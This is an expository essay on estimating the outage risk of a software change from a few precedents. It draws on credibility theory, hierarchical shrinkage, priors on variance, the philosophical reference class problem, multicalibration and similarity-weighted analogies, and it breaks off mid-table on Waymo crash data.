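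Shrinking a fragile service's estimated outage rate toward the average for sturdier services can make it too low, as happened with the estimate of Roberto Clemente's batting average. Limited translation caps how far shrinkage can move an estimate from the observed rate, but it helps little with only three precedents, because the cap is a multiple of a standard deviation that depends on the unknown outage rate. For three changes, that standard deviation is 11 percentage points if the true rate is 4% and 27 points if it is one in three. If one of the three changes caused an outage, borrowing the limit of 0.68 standard deviations would keep the estimate above about 26% in the first case and 15% in the second.

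Information from outside the short record is more useful, as Clemente's earlier seasons were. A hierarchical model can include some of it as an extra level. *Credibility estimators in multiplicative models* (Ohlsson, 2006) estimates insurance risk for about 2,500 car models in Sweden, most of which have too few claims to be rated alone. Car models of the same brand tend to have similar risks, so Ohlsson shrinks each model's estimate towards its brand's and each brand's towards the overall mean. A new car model with no claims history starts from its brand's estimate. An agent could nest services within teams or software platforms in the same way, but it would then have to estimate another between-group variance.

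### Eight schools and the prior on the spread

A second standard dataset shows how little can be learned from a few groups about how much they differ. *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981) analysed randomised experiments in eight schools that tested whether coaching raised scores on the verbal section of the SAT, an American college admission test. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) lists the estimated gains as 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors from 9 to 18 points.

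The variance of the eight estimates is 109 and the average squared standard error is 166, so we would expect luck alone to produce at least this much variation, even though the gain of 28 points stands out from the others. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a V of −57. An analyst who followed the actuaries' rule would replace it with zero and give all eight schools the same effect.

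The data are also compatible with real differences. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) treats 5 points as a plausible standard deviation between schools, and in Gelman's 2006 analysis the data support values up to about 20. The school with the 28-point gain has a standard error of 15, so its own result gets a weight of 10% if the standard deviation between schools is 5 points, 31% if it is 10, and 64% if it is 20.

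Even with data from a few dozen groups, an estimate of how much they differ can be very uncertain. Efron and Morris also estimated how much the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, varied among 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood samples from 5,171 people. Plausible values for the between-city variance ranged from 0.0040 to 0.0372, a ninefold difference.

A Bayesian analyst deals with this by putting a prior on the spread itself and averaging over the plausible values. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many groups, but it can determine the answer when there are few, and Gelman shows that some priors that look neutral are far from neutral. The data never completely rule out a spread of zero, because luck could have produced any amount of variation in the groups' results. A prior that concentrates probability near zero can therefore pull the answer there regardless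 of the data.

Users of one popular default prior, an inverse-gamma distribution on the variance with both parameters set to 0.001, regarded it as uninformative. On the eight schools, it concentrated the posterior near zero and shrank the schools' results much more than the data required. A uniform prior on the standard deviation gave sensible results for the same data.

When Gelman kept only the first three schools, however, the uniform prior allowed too much variation between schools. The posterior gave weight to standard deviations well above 100 points, on a test scored from 200 to 800. Such values imply almost no shrinkage. Gelman replaced the uniform prior with a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, and set its scale to 25 points, a little above the spread one would expect. This removed most of the posterior's unrealistic tail. In 2006 Gelman advised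 starting with the uniform prior but using something like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

By 2018, in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman had moved away from uniform priors and favoured a half-normal distribution, whose tail falls off faster than the half-Cauchy's. For analysts who want a single best value of the spread instead of a full posterior, the same post recommends priors that keep this value above zero but let it come as close to zero as the data suggest. That would prevent the all-or-nothing pooling of the eight schools. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), the inverse-gamma family usually gave more biased estimates of the spread than the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, but shorter intervals with similar coverage.

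Very large standard deviations are less of a worry for outage rates than they were with three schools, because rates between 0 and 1 with a mean of 4% can't have a standard deviation above 19.6 points. Reaching that limit would require every service to break either always or never. The greater danger is a prior concentrated near zero, which would make the agent dismiss every service's history.

### An agent that doesn't know which world it is in

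Suppose the agent knows that the company's services follow either world A or world B and considers the two equally likely. This is a simple prior on the spread, with half the probability on 4 points and half on 12. The one outage in three changes on the agent's own service is now evidence about which world holds, as well as about the service itself.

The chance that a service has exactly one outage in three changes is 10.2% in world A and 5.1% in world B. An agent that starts at even odds and sees this record therefore ends up at about two to one in favour of world A. A single outage is more typical of world A because most services in world B almost never break, and the few that do tend to break repeatedly.

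Weighting the two worlds' estimates by the new probabilities gives 0.666 × 7.4% + 0.334 × 22.9%, or about 12.5%. The same calculation gives an estimate for each possible record:

| Outages in three changes | Odds of A to B | Estimate in world A | Estimate in world B | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about even | 3.5% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1 to 2.5 | 11.2% | 44.3% | 34.8% |
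| 3 | 1 to 24 | 15.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% |

The combined estimate rises faster after the first outage because repeated outages also make world B, where precedents get more weight, more likely. No single value of k reproduces the whole column. For the actual record, averaging the two values of k and using the formula once would give 9.7%, and averaging the two estimates without updating the odds would give 15.1%.

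This hedge is a compromise, as the expected squared errors show:

| How the agent weighs three precedents | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always with world A's weight | 0.0014 | 0.0114 | 0.0064 |
| Always with world B's weight | 0.0053 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 |
| Combined estimate | 0.0023 | 0.0060 | 0.0042 |

In either world, an agent that knew which world it was in would do better than the combined estimate. In world A, even stating the base rate every time does better, with an error of 0.0016. But the combined estimate avoids the large errors that come from confidently using the wrong weight, and it has the lowest average error when the worlds are equally likely.

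Uncertainty about k also widens the range of rates that the agent should consider possible. Given the record, the variance of the service's true rate is the average of the variances within the two worlds plus a term that comes from the distance between their estimates. An agent that plugs in a single k leaves out the second term.

With both parts, the standard deviation around 12.5% is 13.2 percentage points. A single k of about 7.3 would give the same 12.5%, but with a standard deviation of only 9.9 points. The agent would then put the chance that the true rate exceeds 30% at about 6% instead of about 10%. If it adopted world A as the likelier one, it would report 7.4% with a standard deviation of 5 points and put that chance at roughly 0.1%. Adopting world B would give too wide a range around an estimate that is probably too high. The difference could matter to an overseer, since whether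 12.5% is low enough to go ahead depends on how much harm a bad outcome would do.

Even the wider range assumes that the agent knows the 4% exactly. Venter points out in *Credibility Theory for Dummies* that the usual derivation of the credibility formula ignores the error in estimating the population mean, which matters in small samples. Dean adds that the formula no longer minimizes expected error once an estimate replaces the true k.

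Records from other services would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If each service has three recorded changes, the agent would need records from about 90 services in world A, or 70 in world B, for the evidence to reach odds of 20 to one on average. The benefit of longer records grows faster than their length, because the worlds differ mainly in how often outages recur in the same service, and the number of pairs of changes in a record grows roughly with the square of its length, from three pairs for three changes to 45 for ten.

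## Choosing the population for the base rate

The calculations so far used a base rate of 4%, which is the outage rate for changes to all services, but the agent could have started from another population. Suppose the service is a database and 10% of changes to databases cause outages. With the same credibility constants, starting from 10% instead of 4% raises the estimate from 7.4% to 12.7% in world A and from 22.9% to 25.0% in world B. The estimate changes by the difference between the two base rates multiplied by 1 − Z, so the choice of population matters most when the precedents get the least weight.

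Narrowing the population probably changes the constants too. Risk varies across all services partly because databases are riskier than, say, help pages. Databases are likely to differ less from one another, which would raise k and lower the weight of the three precedents.

### One case, many classes

When someone uses the frequency of an outcome in a set of cases as its probability in a single case, philosophers call the set a *reference class* and the step *direct inference*. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, gives the example of Roland, a male Austrian. If 27.3% of male Austrians smoke and we know nothing else about Roland, the probability that he smokes is 27.3%. If we then learn that he is 32, and that 35.7% of male Austrians of that age smoke, the probability becomes 35.7%. Roland also belongs to many other classes with different frequencies,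 and in 1949 Hans Reichenbach called the ambiguity over which class to use the problem of the reference class.

The standard advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces this advice to Reichenbach, but the logician John Venn had already seen the difficulty of choosing a class in the nineteenth century. His example was estimating how long a man named John Smith will live. Smith is an Englishman, but he also comes from a particular part of England and lives in a particular place, and many such facts have some bearing on his lifespan. Venn rejected the narrowest classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason", because they contain too few people to give a stable average.

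Wallmann points out that in personalised medicine, the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often still too broad to help with a diagnosis. In the outage example, three changes are clearly too few for reliable statistics, so an agent that followed the standard advice would discard the precedents and use the rate for databases or for all services.

A reference class can also mislead by omitting one decisive fact. Roth and Tolbert recount an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the club, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few members were, so the woman had apparently used race as her reference class. But every attendant wore a uniform, so a class based on clothing would have given the right answer.

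The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects the main alternatives to the frequency view of probability as well as the frequency view itself. On the logical view, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which depends on how the evidence describes the case. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features define the set-up. On the subjective view, it is a degree of belief. If the only requirement is that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, the theory gives no reason to prefer 4% to 33%. If beliefs must also fit the known frequencies, the person still has to choose which frequencies to use.

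Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, for example as the probability of an outage given that the change is to a database. This removes the puzzle of which probability is the true one, but he concedes that it doesn't settle which condition to use. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Jonathan Fuller had proposed reading medical probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan replies that doctors would still face the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations to base those beliefs on.

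### Classes that overlap

Preferring the narrower class doesn't help when neither class contains the other. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a version of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten of the attendees are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

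With these numbers, counting settles the matter. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If a few more people had paid, counting would not resolve the conflict.

The agent could easily face the same conflict. Suppose the planned change raises a service's memory limit, and 2 of the company's 200 earlier changes of that kind caused an outage. The outage rate is then 1% for this kind of change but one in three for changes to this service, and nobody has changed this service's memory limit before.

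Reichenbach thought that no inference was possible in such cases until someone gathered data on the overlap. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed in 2001 to report the range between the two frequencies, which for Alfred is 10% to 33%. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, derives a single number instead. Imagine drawing one member from each class and keeping only the pairs in which both members had the same outcome, as they must if both are the same case. If the outcome has frequency r₁ in one class and r₂ in the other, its frequency among the kept pairs is

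r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. If 60% of people in south-facing flats own cars and 40% of people on the third floor do, the formula gives 50%. If the frequencies are 60% and 70%, it gives 78%, which is higher than either because membership in each class is evidence that Robert owns a car. For Alfred, the formula gives about 5%.

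The formula treats 50% as the neutral point, so it is unsuitable for rare events. Suppose a change belongs to two classes that both have an outage rate of 4%, the same as the whole population. Belonging to either class doesn't make an outage more or less likely, yet the formula lowers the estimate to 0.17%.

A rival formula by the philosopher John Pollock avoids this by including the population's frequency. It multiplies the odds in the two classes and divides by the odds in the population, where the odds are the probability of an outage divided by the probability of none. If the frequency is 4% in both classes and in the population, the formula gives 4%. Thorn objects that it leads to peculiar results because Pollock's population is the set of all objects, in which almost any property is rare. For instance, if the frequency is 50% in both classes and 1% in the population, the formula gives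 99%.

Thorn's objection is much weaker when the population is all of a company's changes. Two independent signs that each raise the risk from 1% to 50% should together raise it well above 50%. For the planned change in world B, combining 22.9% for the service with 1% for memory-limit changes gives 6.7% by Pollock's formula and 0.3% by Thorn's. If the service is riskier than average, 0.3% can't be right, because it is lower than the rate for memory-limit changes in general. But Pollock's formula is exact only if being a change to the service and being a memory-limit change are independent, both among changes that cause outages and among changes that don't. The agent would need records of memory-limit changes to fragile services to check this.

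### A narrow class with few cases

In the original example, the classes are nested, since changes to this service are a subset of changes to all services. The narrow class is more relevant, but its frequency is much less certain. Wallmann calls this the conflict of narrowness and precision.

Kyburg and Teng's rules for nested classes start from an interval of possible frequencies for each class. If one interval contains the other, the rules select the tighter interval, whichever class it comes from. Otherwise, they select the interval for the more specific class.

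Wallmann objects that a tiny difference in the data can greatly change the answer. Suppose the frequency in the narrow class is between 20% and 60%. If the frequency in the broad class is 20%, it falls within that range, so the answer is 20%. If it is 19%, it falls outside the range, and the answer becomes "between 20% and 60%".

The outage example has the same problem. The 95% interval for one outage in three changes runs from 0.8% to 91% and contains 4%, so the rules give 4% and the precedents have no effect. With two outages in three changes, the interval would run from 9% to 99% and exclude 4%, so the rules would not use the base rate. One more outage among the three changes would move the answer from 4% to almost any risk above 9%.

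Wallmann also repeats an example by Stone. A company orders balls for its urns, of which 51% are red and the rest are black. We know only that between 1% and 52% of the balls ordered by its Taiwan division are red. Someone draws a ball from an urn made in Taiwan, and we win a meal if we guess its colour. Because 51% lies within the wider interval, Kyburg and Teng's rules make the probability of red 51%, so we should guess red. Stone and Wallmann would guess black, since nearly all the possible frequencies for Taiwan are below one half. The rules depend only on how the intervals overlap, not on where in an interval the true frequency is likely to be. When the interval comes from a sample, the values near its middle usually fit the data best.

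### Treating a class as an arbitrary subset

Thorn handles the same conflict by using the *expected frequency* in the narrow class, which is the average of its possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. Wallmann presents the argument for this as one about accuracy. If a forecaster must state the same probability for every member of a class, the frequency in the class gives the best Brier score, and if that frequency is unknown, its expected value gives the best expected score. In *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018) likewise argue that when several classes compete, the probability for the single case is best understood as an expected value. The 7.4% and 22.9% from the credibility formula are expected frequencies in this sense.

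The source of the method's weights is disputed. Thorn treats the narrow class as if it were an arbitrary subset of the broad one. In one of his examples, a military company has 100 members, including 25 non-commissioned officers (NCOs), and its ten-member command unit has either 2 or 3 NCOs. Of the company's possible ten-member subsets that contain 2 or 3 NCOs, 51.5% contain 2. Weighting the two possible NCO rates, 20% and 30%, accordingly gives a probability of 24.85% that a given member of the unit is an NCO.

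Wallmann keeps 20% as the lower possibility and varies the higher one:

| Possible shares of NCOs in the unit | Thorn's estimate |
|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | 26.6% |
| 20% or 50% | 24.6% |
| 20% or 60% | 21.6% |
| 20% or 70% | 20.3% |

The estimate falls as the higher possibility rises, because subsets far from the company's average are rare. Ten-member subsets with 2 NCOs outnumber those with 7 by about 156 to one.

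The variance of the frequency among arbitrary subsets shows why. If a population of N cases has frequency r, the frequencies in its subsets of n cases have variance

[r(1 − r)/n] × [(N − n)/(N − 1)]

When N is much larger than n, this is almost exactly the variance of an average of n independent outcomes. Arbitrary subsets therefore differ only by luck. In Thorn's company, 95% of ten-member subsets have between 0% and 50% NCOs. For 100-member subsets of a company of 1,000, the range narrows to 17% to 33%.

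The classes people use in practice differ in their rates much more than arbitrary subsets would. Wallmann notes that smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with gender, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if these groups were arbitrary. People choose such classes because they suspect, often correctly, that the classes are causally connected to the outcome.

If the agent treated services as arbitrary subsets, it would be assuming that the company's changes had been assigned to services at random. Every service would then have the same true outage rate, so the between-group variance would be zero and three precedents would provide no information about the next change. With 1,000 changes per service, observed outage rates would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, far below the 4 and 12 points in Worlds A and B.

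Thorn acknowledges that the method goes wrong when knowledge of the narrow class comes from a sample, and credits Wallmann with raising the problem. In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn revises the method to also use the fact that most large samples resemble the set they come from. In Thorn's example, 20% of 10 million Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, but 40% did in a sample of 1,000 of Nuremberg's 100,000 voters. The revised method puts the expected share in Nuremberg between 38.6% and 39.9%. With a sample of 100 voters, the range is 35.7% to 39.4%.

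These answers are sensible, but they don't follow from applying Bayes' rule to arbitrary subsets. If Nuremberg's voters were an arbitrary subset of Bavaria's, we would still expect the 99,000 outside the sample to vote like other Bavarians, and our estimate for the city would be 20.2%. The revised method also gives a wide range when samples are very small. In a class of ten drawn from a population with a frequency of 50%, two cases without the outcome give an estimate anywhere from 18% to 35%.

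### A prior built from the classes people use

Wallmann keeps the expected frequency but drops the arbitrary subsets. In their place he puts the narrower classes that people actually use for direct inference, and he calls the distribution of frequencies across those classes the *natural distribution*. It serves as the prior for the narrow class's frequency, and Bayes' rule updates it on the sample from that class:

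probability of frequency v after the sample ∝ (share of classes in use with frequency v) × (probability of the sample if the frequency is v)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The estimate for the single case is the average of the possible values of v, weighted by these probabilities. In Wallmann's example, 8 of 16 sampled members of a class have the outcome. That result is about 3,500 times as probable if the frequency in the class is 50% than if it is 10%, so only a very lopsided prior would outweigh the sample.

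This has the same structure as statistical hierarchical shrinkage. The classes in use correspond to the groups, and the natural distribution to the distribution of the groups' true rates. The mean of the natural distribution is the base rate if narrower classes have the broad frequency on average, which Wallmann suggests one might assume. If the classes are the company's services, Wallmann's formula reproduces the earlier estimates of 7.4% in world A and 22.9% in world B. The agent then doesn't need to choose between this service and all services as the reference class, because it uses both.

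Wallmann leaves the natural distribution to further research. One suggestion is to collect direct inferences that people have drawn and look at the frequencies in the subclasses they used. This collection would probably exaggerate the differences between classes, because people have more reason to mention a class when its frequency stands out. An agent that relied on it would give a few precedents too much weight. A complete list of a company's services doesn't have this bias, since it includes the unremarkable ones.

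Someone must also choose the family of classes. If the agent sorts changes by service in world B, this service's record gives an estimate of 22.9%. If it sorts them by kind, the record of 2 outages in 200 memory-limit changes gives an estimate close to 1%, unless kinds of change hardly differ in risk. People use both sorts of class, and Wallmann's formula works equally well with either. A hierarchical model can include effects for both the service and the kind of change, but its designer must still pick those two attributes from the many the company records. Data can show which attributes predicted outages, but only if each value of the attribute has enough cases.

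### What large numbers of predictions make possible

Roth and Tolbert distinguish the problem of predicting one case from what they call the reference class problem at scale, which arises when two models fit the data equally well but often give the same cases very different probabilities. For example, if a hospital offers home nursing to the patients most likely to need readmission, its choice between two such models determines who gets a visit. Roth and Tolbert argue that, with enough data, at least one of the models can always be corrected until the two largely agree.

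A model is consistent with a reference class, within a tolerance ε, if its average prediction for the class is within ε of the frequency there. If 4% of all changes cause outages, a model that predicts 4% for every change is consistent with the class of all changes. But if 10% of database changes cause outages, the model is inconsistent with that class at a tolerance of 2 percentage points. A model is *multicalibrated* over a collection of classes if it is consistent with all of them. The classes may overlap, so we don't have to choose whether to treat a change to a database's memory limit as a database change or a memory-limit change.

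Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018, along with a procedure for achieving it. The procedure finds a class on which the model is inconsistent and shifts all its predictions there by the average error. If the class contains a share μ of all cases and the average error is d, the shift lowers the Brier score by μd², so each correction makes the model more accurate. The score can't go below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. The procedure needs a moderate amount of data as long as no class is very rare.

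Two models can both be multicalibrated over the same classes and still disagree about many individual cases. When they differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases, Roth and Tolbert resolve the disagreement by making those cases a new reference class.

1. Separate the cases where model 1 gives the higher probability from those where model 2 does. At least one of these sets contains ε/2 or more of all cases.
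2. Within that set, the models' average predictions are more than ε apart. Whatever the actual frequency is, it must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them.
3. Measure the frequency in the set. This shows which model is wrong there, and shifting that model's predictions lowers its Brier score.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on fewer than a share ε of cases.

Each round lowers a Brier score by an amount on the order of ε³, so the number of rounds is at most on the order of 1/ε³. Roth and Tolbert consider two models with Brier scores of 0.1 or less and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases are enough for the models to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The number of cases needed doesn't grow with the amount of information the models use about each case.

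To see how such a test works in the outage example, suppose one agent weighs precedents as if it were in world A and another as if it were in world B. For a service with one outage in three changes, the first agent puts the chance of an outage on the next change at 7.4%, and the second puts it at 22.9%. If the company has 1,000 services and is in world A, about 102 of them have that record. One more change to each of these would cause about 8 outages in total, while the second agent's estimates imply 23. In world B, about 51 services would have that record, and one more change to each would cause about 12 outages in total, while the first agent's estimates imply 4. The agents don't need to know in advance which population is right, because the outcomes where they disagree show whose estimates are wrong.

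The guarantee covers averages over large sets of cases, and Roth and Tolbert state that the problem of individual prediction remains. Services with identical records still differ in their true rates, so a model that is right about their average can be wrong about any one of them. Three changes to a single service are far too few to test a model on as a separate class. The planned change may also be among the 5% of cases on which the models still disagree.

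A tolerance of 5 points is also too loose for rare events, since predictions of 0% and 4.9% would count as agreeing. With a tolerance of 1 point and the base rate's Brier score of 0.0384 as the starting point, the same formula gives about 6 million cases. A large technology company might have records of that many changes, but most companies would not.

### Choosing classes by what is at stake

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In Höltgen's view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which includes a choice of which facts to consider. This holds even for dice, where the usual method considers only their symmetry. An event has no true probability that a method could miss, so it is sensible to choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases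 one cares about.

Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. The sets that matter are those in which every event has the same cost or benefit, because calibration on each of them lets the decision-maker work out the total cost of a policy in advance. Suppose payment services break more often than help pages, and each outage on them costs the company far more. An agent that always states 4% may predict the total number of outages correctly and still badly underestimate their cost. The cost of an outage is therefore a good reason to check payment services separately.

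The agent needs grounds for expecting a method to stay calibrated. Höltgen proves a bound on how often past performance would mislead. If a method's predictions are off by 20 percentage points on average over a large population, at most about 10% of samples of 200 predictions would show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. The bound doesn't help with a handful of cases. Höltgen accepts that someone facing only a few serious decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer, can't assume calibration across them, and suggests being more risk-averse there. Judging methods by their calibration removes the puzzle of which reference class is the true one, but an agent deciding on one risky change still has to choose a method without being able to test it on similar cases.

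### Averaging over several classes

In practice, forecasters often consult several reference classes at once. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post by a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), gives one example in which the task is to predict Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but was now $1,800, so that history was a poor guide. The classes of all shares and of car makers' shares were worse. For the life expectancy of North Korea's leader, possible classes included North Korean men of his age, his own family, and dictators of small nuclear powers. The post concludes that every reference class depends on some model of the world, and recommends considering several models.

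In the comments on the post, one forecaster argues that weighting the reference classes can work much better than averaging them equally, because some are less applicable, more fragile or too closely correlated with others. The post's author agrees that a simple average beats a single model, but considers it worse than working out what each model contributes. Another reader points out that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary, so any weights cover only the classes someone happened to think of.

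When one class contains the other, taking an equal average of their rates amounts to setting Z at one half in the credibility formula, which is correct only when the number of precedents equals k. Averaging 4% and 33% gives 18.7%. With three precedents, this is fairly close to the best estimate of 22.9% in world B but far above the 7.4% in world A. The average would still be 18.7% if the service had caused 100 outages in 300 changes.

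Averaging the rates of overlapping classes has a different weakness, because the result can't fall outside the range of those rates. Suppose two independent warning signs each raise the risk of an outage from 4% to 20%. When both are present, averaging gives 20%, but Pollock's formula gives 60%, because each sign is further evidence of danger.

Averaging base rates is appropriate when the classes are mutually exclusive and the agent doesn't know which one applies. If it can't tell whether the service is a database, it can weight the rate for databases and the rate for other services by the probability that the service belongs to each group. It should be more careful about averaging classes that are nearly the same. If almost all the company's databases are also its oldest services, averaging the rates for "databases", "old services" and "all services" counts one group twice.

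## How much a similar precedent should count

After choosing a population for the base rate, the agent must decide how much weight to give each precedent. The credibility formula counts every precedent as one full, independent case. But the change that caused the outage may have been of a different kind from the planned one, or all three changes may have happened on the same bad evening. Either is a reason to give the record less weight. A search tool may also have found the precedents because something had broken. In that case the record itself is wrong, and giving it less weight doesn't fix it.

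### Counting a precedent as part of a case

The simplest correction gives each precedent a similarity weight w, from 0 for an irrelevant case to 1 for one as relevant as another trial of the planned change. The agent then adds up weights instead of cases. If x is 1 for an outage and 0 for an uneventful change, the estimate is

(k × base rate + sum of w × x) / (k + sum of w)

If every weight is 1, this is the credibility formula. Suppose the planned change adjusts a timeout, and the agent counts any precedent that did something else as half a case. The estimate then depends heavily on which precedents those were:

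| How the agent counts the three precedents | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| All three in full | 7.4% | 22.9% |
| The outage as half a case | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| The two uneventful changes as half a case each | 7.7% | 29.1% |
| All three as a tenth of a case each | 4.4% | 8.5% |

Many forecasters instead use a plain similarity-weighted average, which leaves out k and the base rate. This average would be 33% in the last row, because equal weights cancel out however small they are. It weights the precedents relative to each other, but doesn't account for whether any of them is similar enough to matter much.

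*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies of how business people use analogies. In the first, on private-equity investments, using a whole class of comparable cases worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. In the second, similarity-weighted forecasts of film revenues were more accurate than those from regression models.

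Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) describe the film forecasts in *Deciding How to Decide*. Ordinary moviegoers read short summaries of the plot, stars and other features of 19 new films, and rated how similar each film was to earlier releases. The forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by these ratings. On average, the forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at spotting films that would earn little.

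Nineteen films is a small test, and some of the accuracy may have come from pooling many people's judgements. An agent that rates similarity by itself doesn't have that advantage. But the usual alternative in the film business was poor. In McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”*, the head of a major studio said he typically used one comparable film for a revenue forecast and had never used more than two. Courtney and colleagues add that people tend to fixate on whichever analogy supports what they already want to do.

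### Half-relevant cases don't add up to certainty

Weighted counts become misleading when the record is long. If each case from a sister service counts as half a case, 1,000 of them count as 500. In world B, the sister service's record would then get a weight of 99.7%, as if enough half-relevant cases could settle the question.

A better model treats the true rates of the two services as correlated. Let r be the correlation, and suppose both services come from the same population, with between-group variance V and average within-group variance W. The sister's outage frequency over n changes has variance V + W/n, and its covariance with the first service's true rate is rV. The best linear weight on the sister's frequency is the covariance divided by the variance:

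rV/(V + W/n) = r × n/(n + k)

This weight is the ordinary credibility weight multiplied by r, so it never exceeds r. With r = 0.5, a thousand cases in world B get a weight of 50%. With three cases in world A, the two methods give similar weights, 5.8% and 6.1%.

A close resemblance doesn't guarantee a high r. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) separates resemblance from r in an experiment where participants value one lottery after seeing results from it and from a second one. Some participants know that the payoffs are independent, while others know that they are positively or negatively correlated. If the correlation is negative, good results from the second lottery are a reason to value the first one less.

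Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tries to learn such correlations from data to help insurers price liability coverage for Waymo's driverless taxis in cities where the taxis have not yet driven. The data cover 648 crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin over roughly 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. They include every reported crash regardless of fault, so the crashes are about ten times as frequent as liability claims.

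Jang divides seven cities into 5,239 small cells and describes each by its roads, pedestrians, land use and past crashes. A small neural network converts each description into 32 numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to cells where human drivers crash about equally often. Jang then averages these numbers across each city and calculates the similarity of two cities from the distance between their averages. The similarity is 0.91 for Austin and Phoenix and 0.87 for Boston and San Francisco.

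The model treats these similarities as correlations between the cities' risks. If San Francisco were the only city with data, the estimate for Boston would move 87% as far from the average as San Francisco's, on a logarithmic scale. About a quarter of the variance between cities (1 − 0.87²) would remain as uncertainty about Boston, no matter how many miles Waymo had driven in San Francisco.

To test the measure, Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that let the crash rate differ between cities did far better than a model with a single common rate, with total log-likelihoods of −28 to −30 against −133 (higher is better). But the model that used the learned similarities scored −30.2, slightly worse than the −28.2 of a model that didn't use similarity.

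The learned measure may still be useful despite this result. In simulations where it was correct by design, a test of this kind needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring it over a simple distance between the cities' features. This test had four, and more crashes in those cities wouldn't solve the problem, because the main source of noise is which cities happen to be in the sample. Likewise, an operations agent would need outcomes from many services, not just three precedents, to check whether its similarity scores are any good.

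### Precedents that share a cause

Suppose engineers made all three earlier changes on one evening, while the storage system underneath was unreliable, so the outcomes are not independent.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two precedents, given the service's true rate. The variance of the sum of n outcomes contains n variances of W and n(n − 1) covariances of ρW. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

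(W/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent precedents would give W/n. The correlated ones therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, three precedents count as 3/2 = 1.5. The observed frequency is still 33%, but its credibility weight falls from 0.115 to 0.061 in world A and from 0.643 to 0.474 in world B. This lowers the estimates to 5.8% and 17.9%.

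As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand changes that evening would count as fewer than two independent ones, so the weight could not exceed 8% in world A or 55% in world B. The correlation cannot be 1 here, because all three changes would then have had the same outcome, and they did not.

The agent should set ρ to the correlation that remains among changes made on the same day, by the same tool or in the same release, after allowing for the service's own rate. It must not use the overall correlation between changes to the same service. Across the population, outcomes within a service are correlated simply because services differ. That correlation is V/(V + W), or 1/(k + 1), which is 4% in world A and 37.5% in world B even if no two changes share a cause. The credibility formula already allows for it, so an agent that also used it as ρ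 would discount its precedents twice.

The Waymo data show how much this can matter. Jang also applies the Bühlmann–Straub formula, the version of credibility for records of unequal size, to each city's total:

| City | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
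| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

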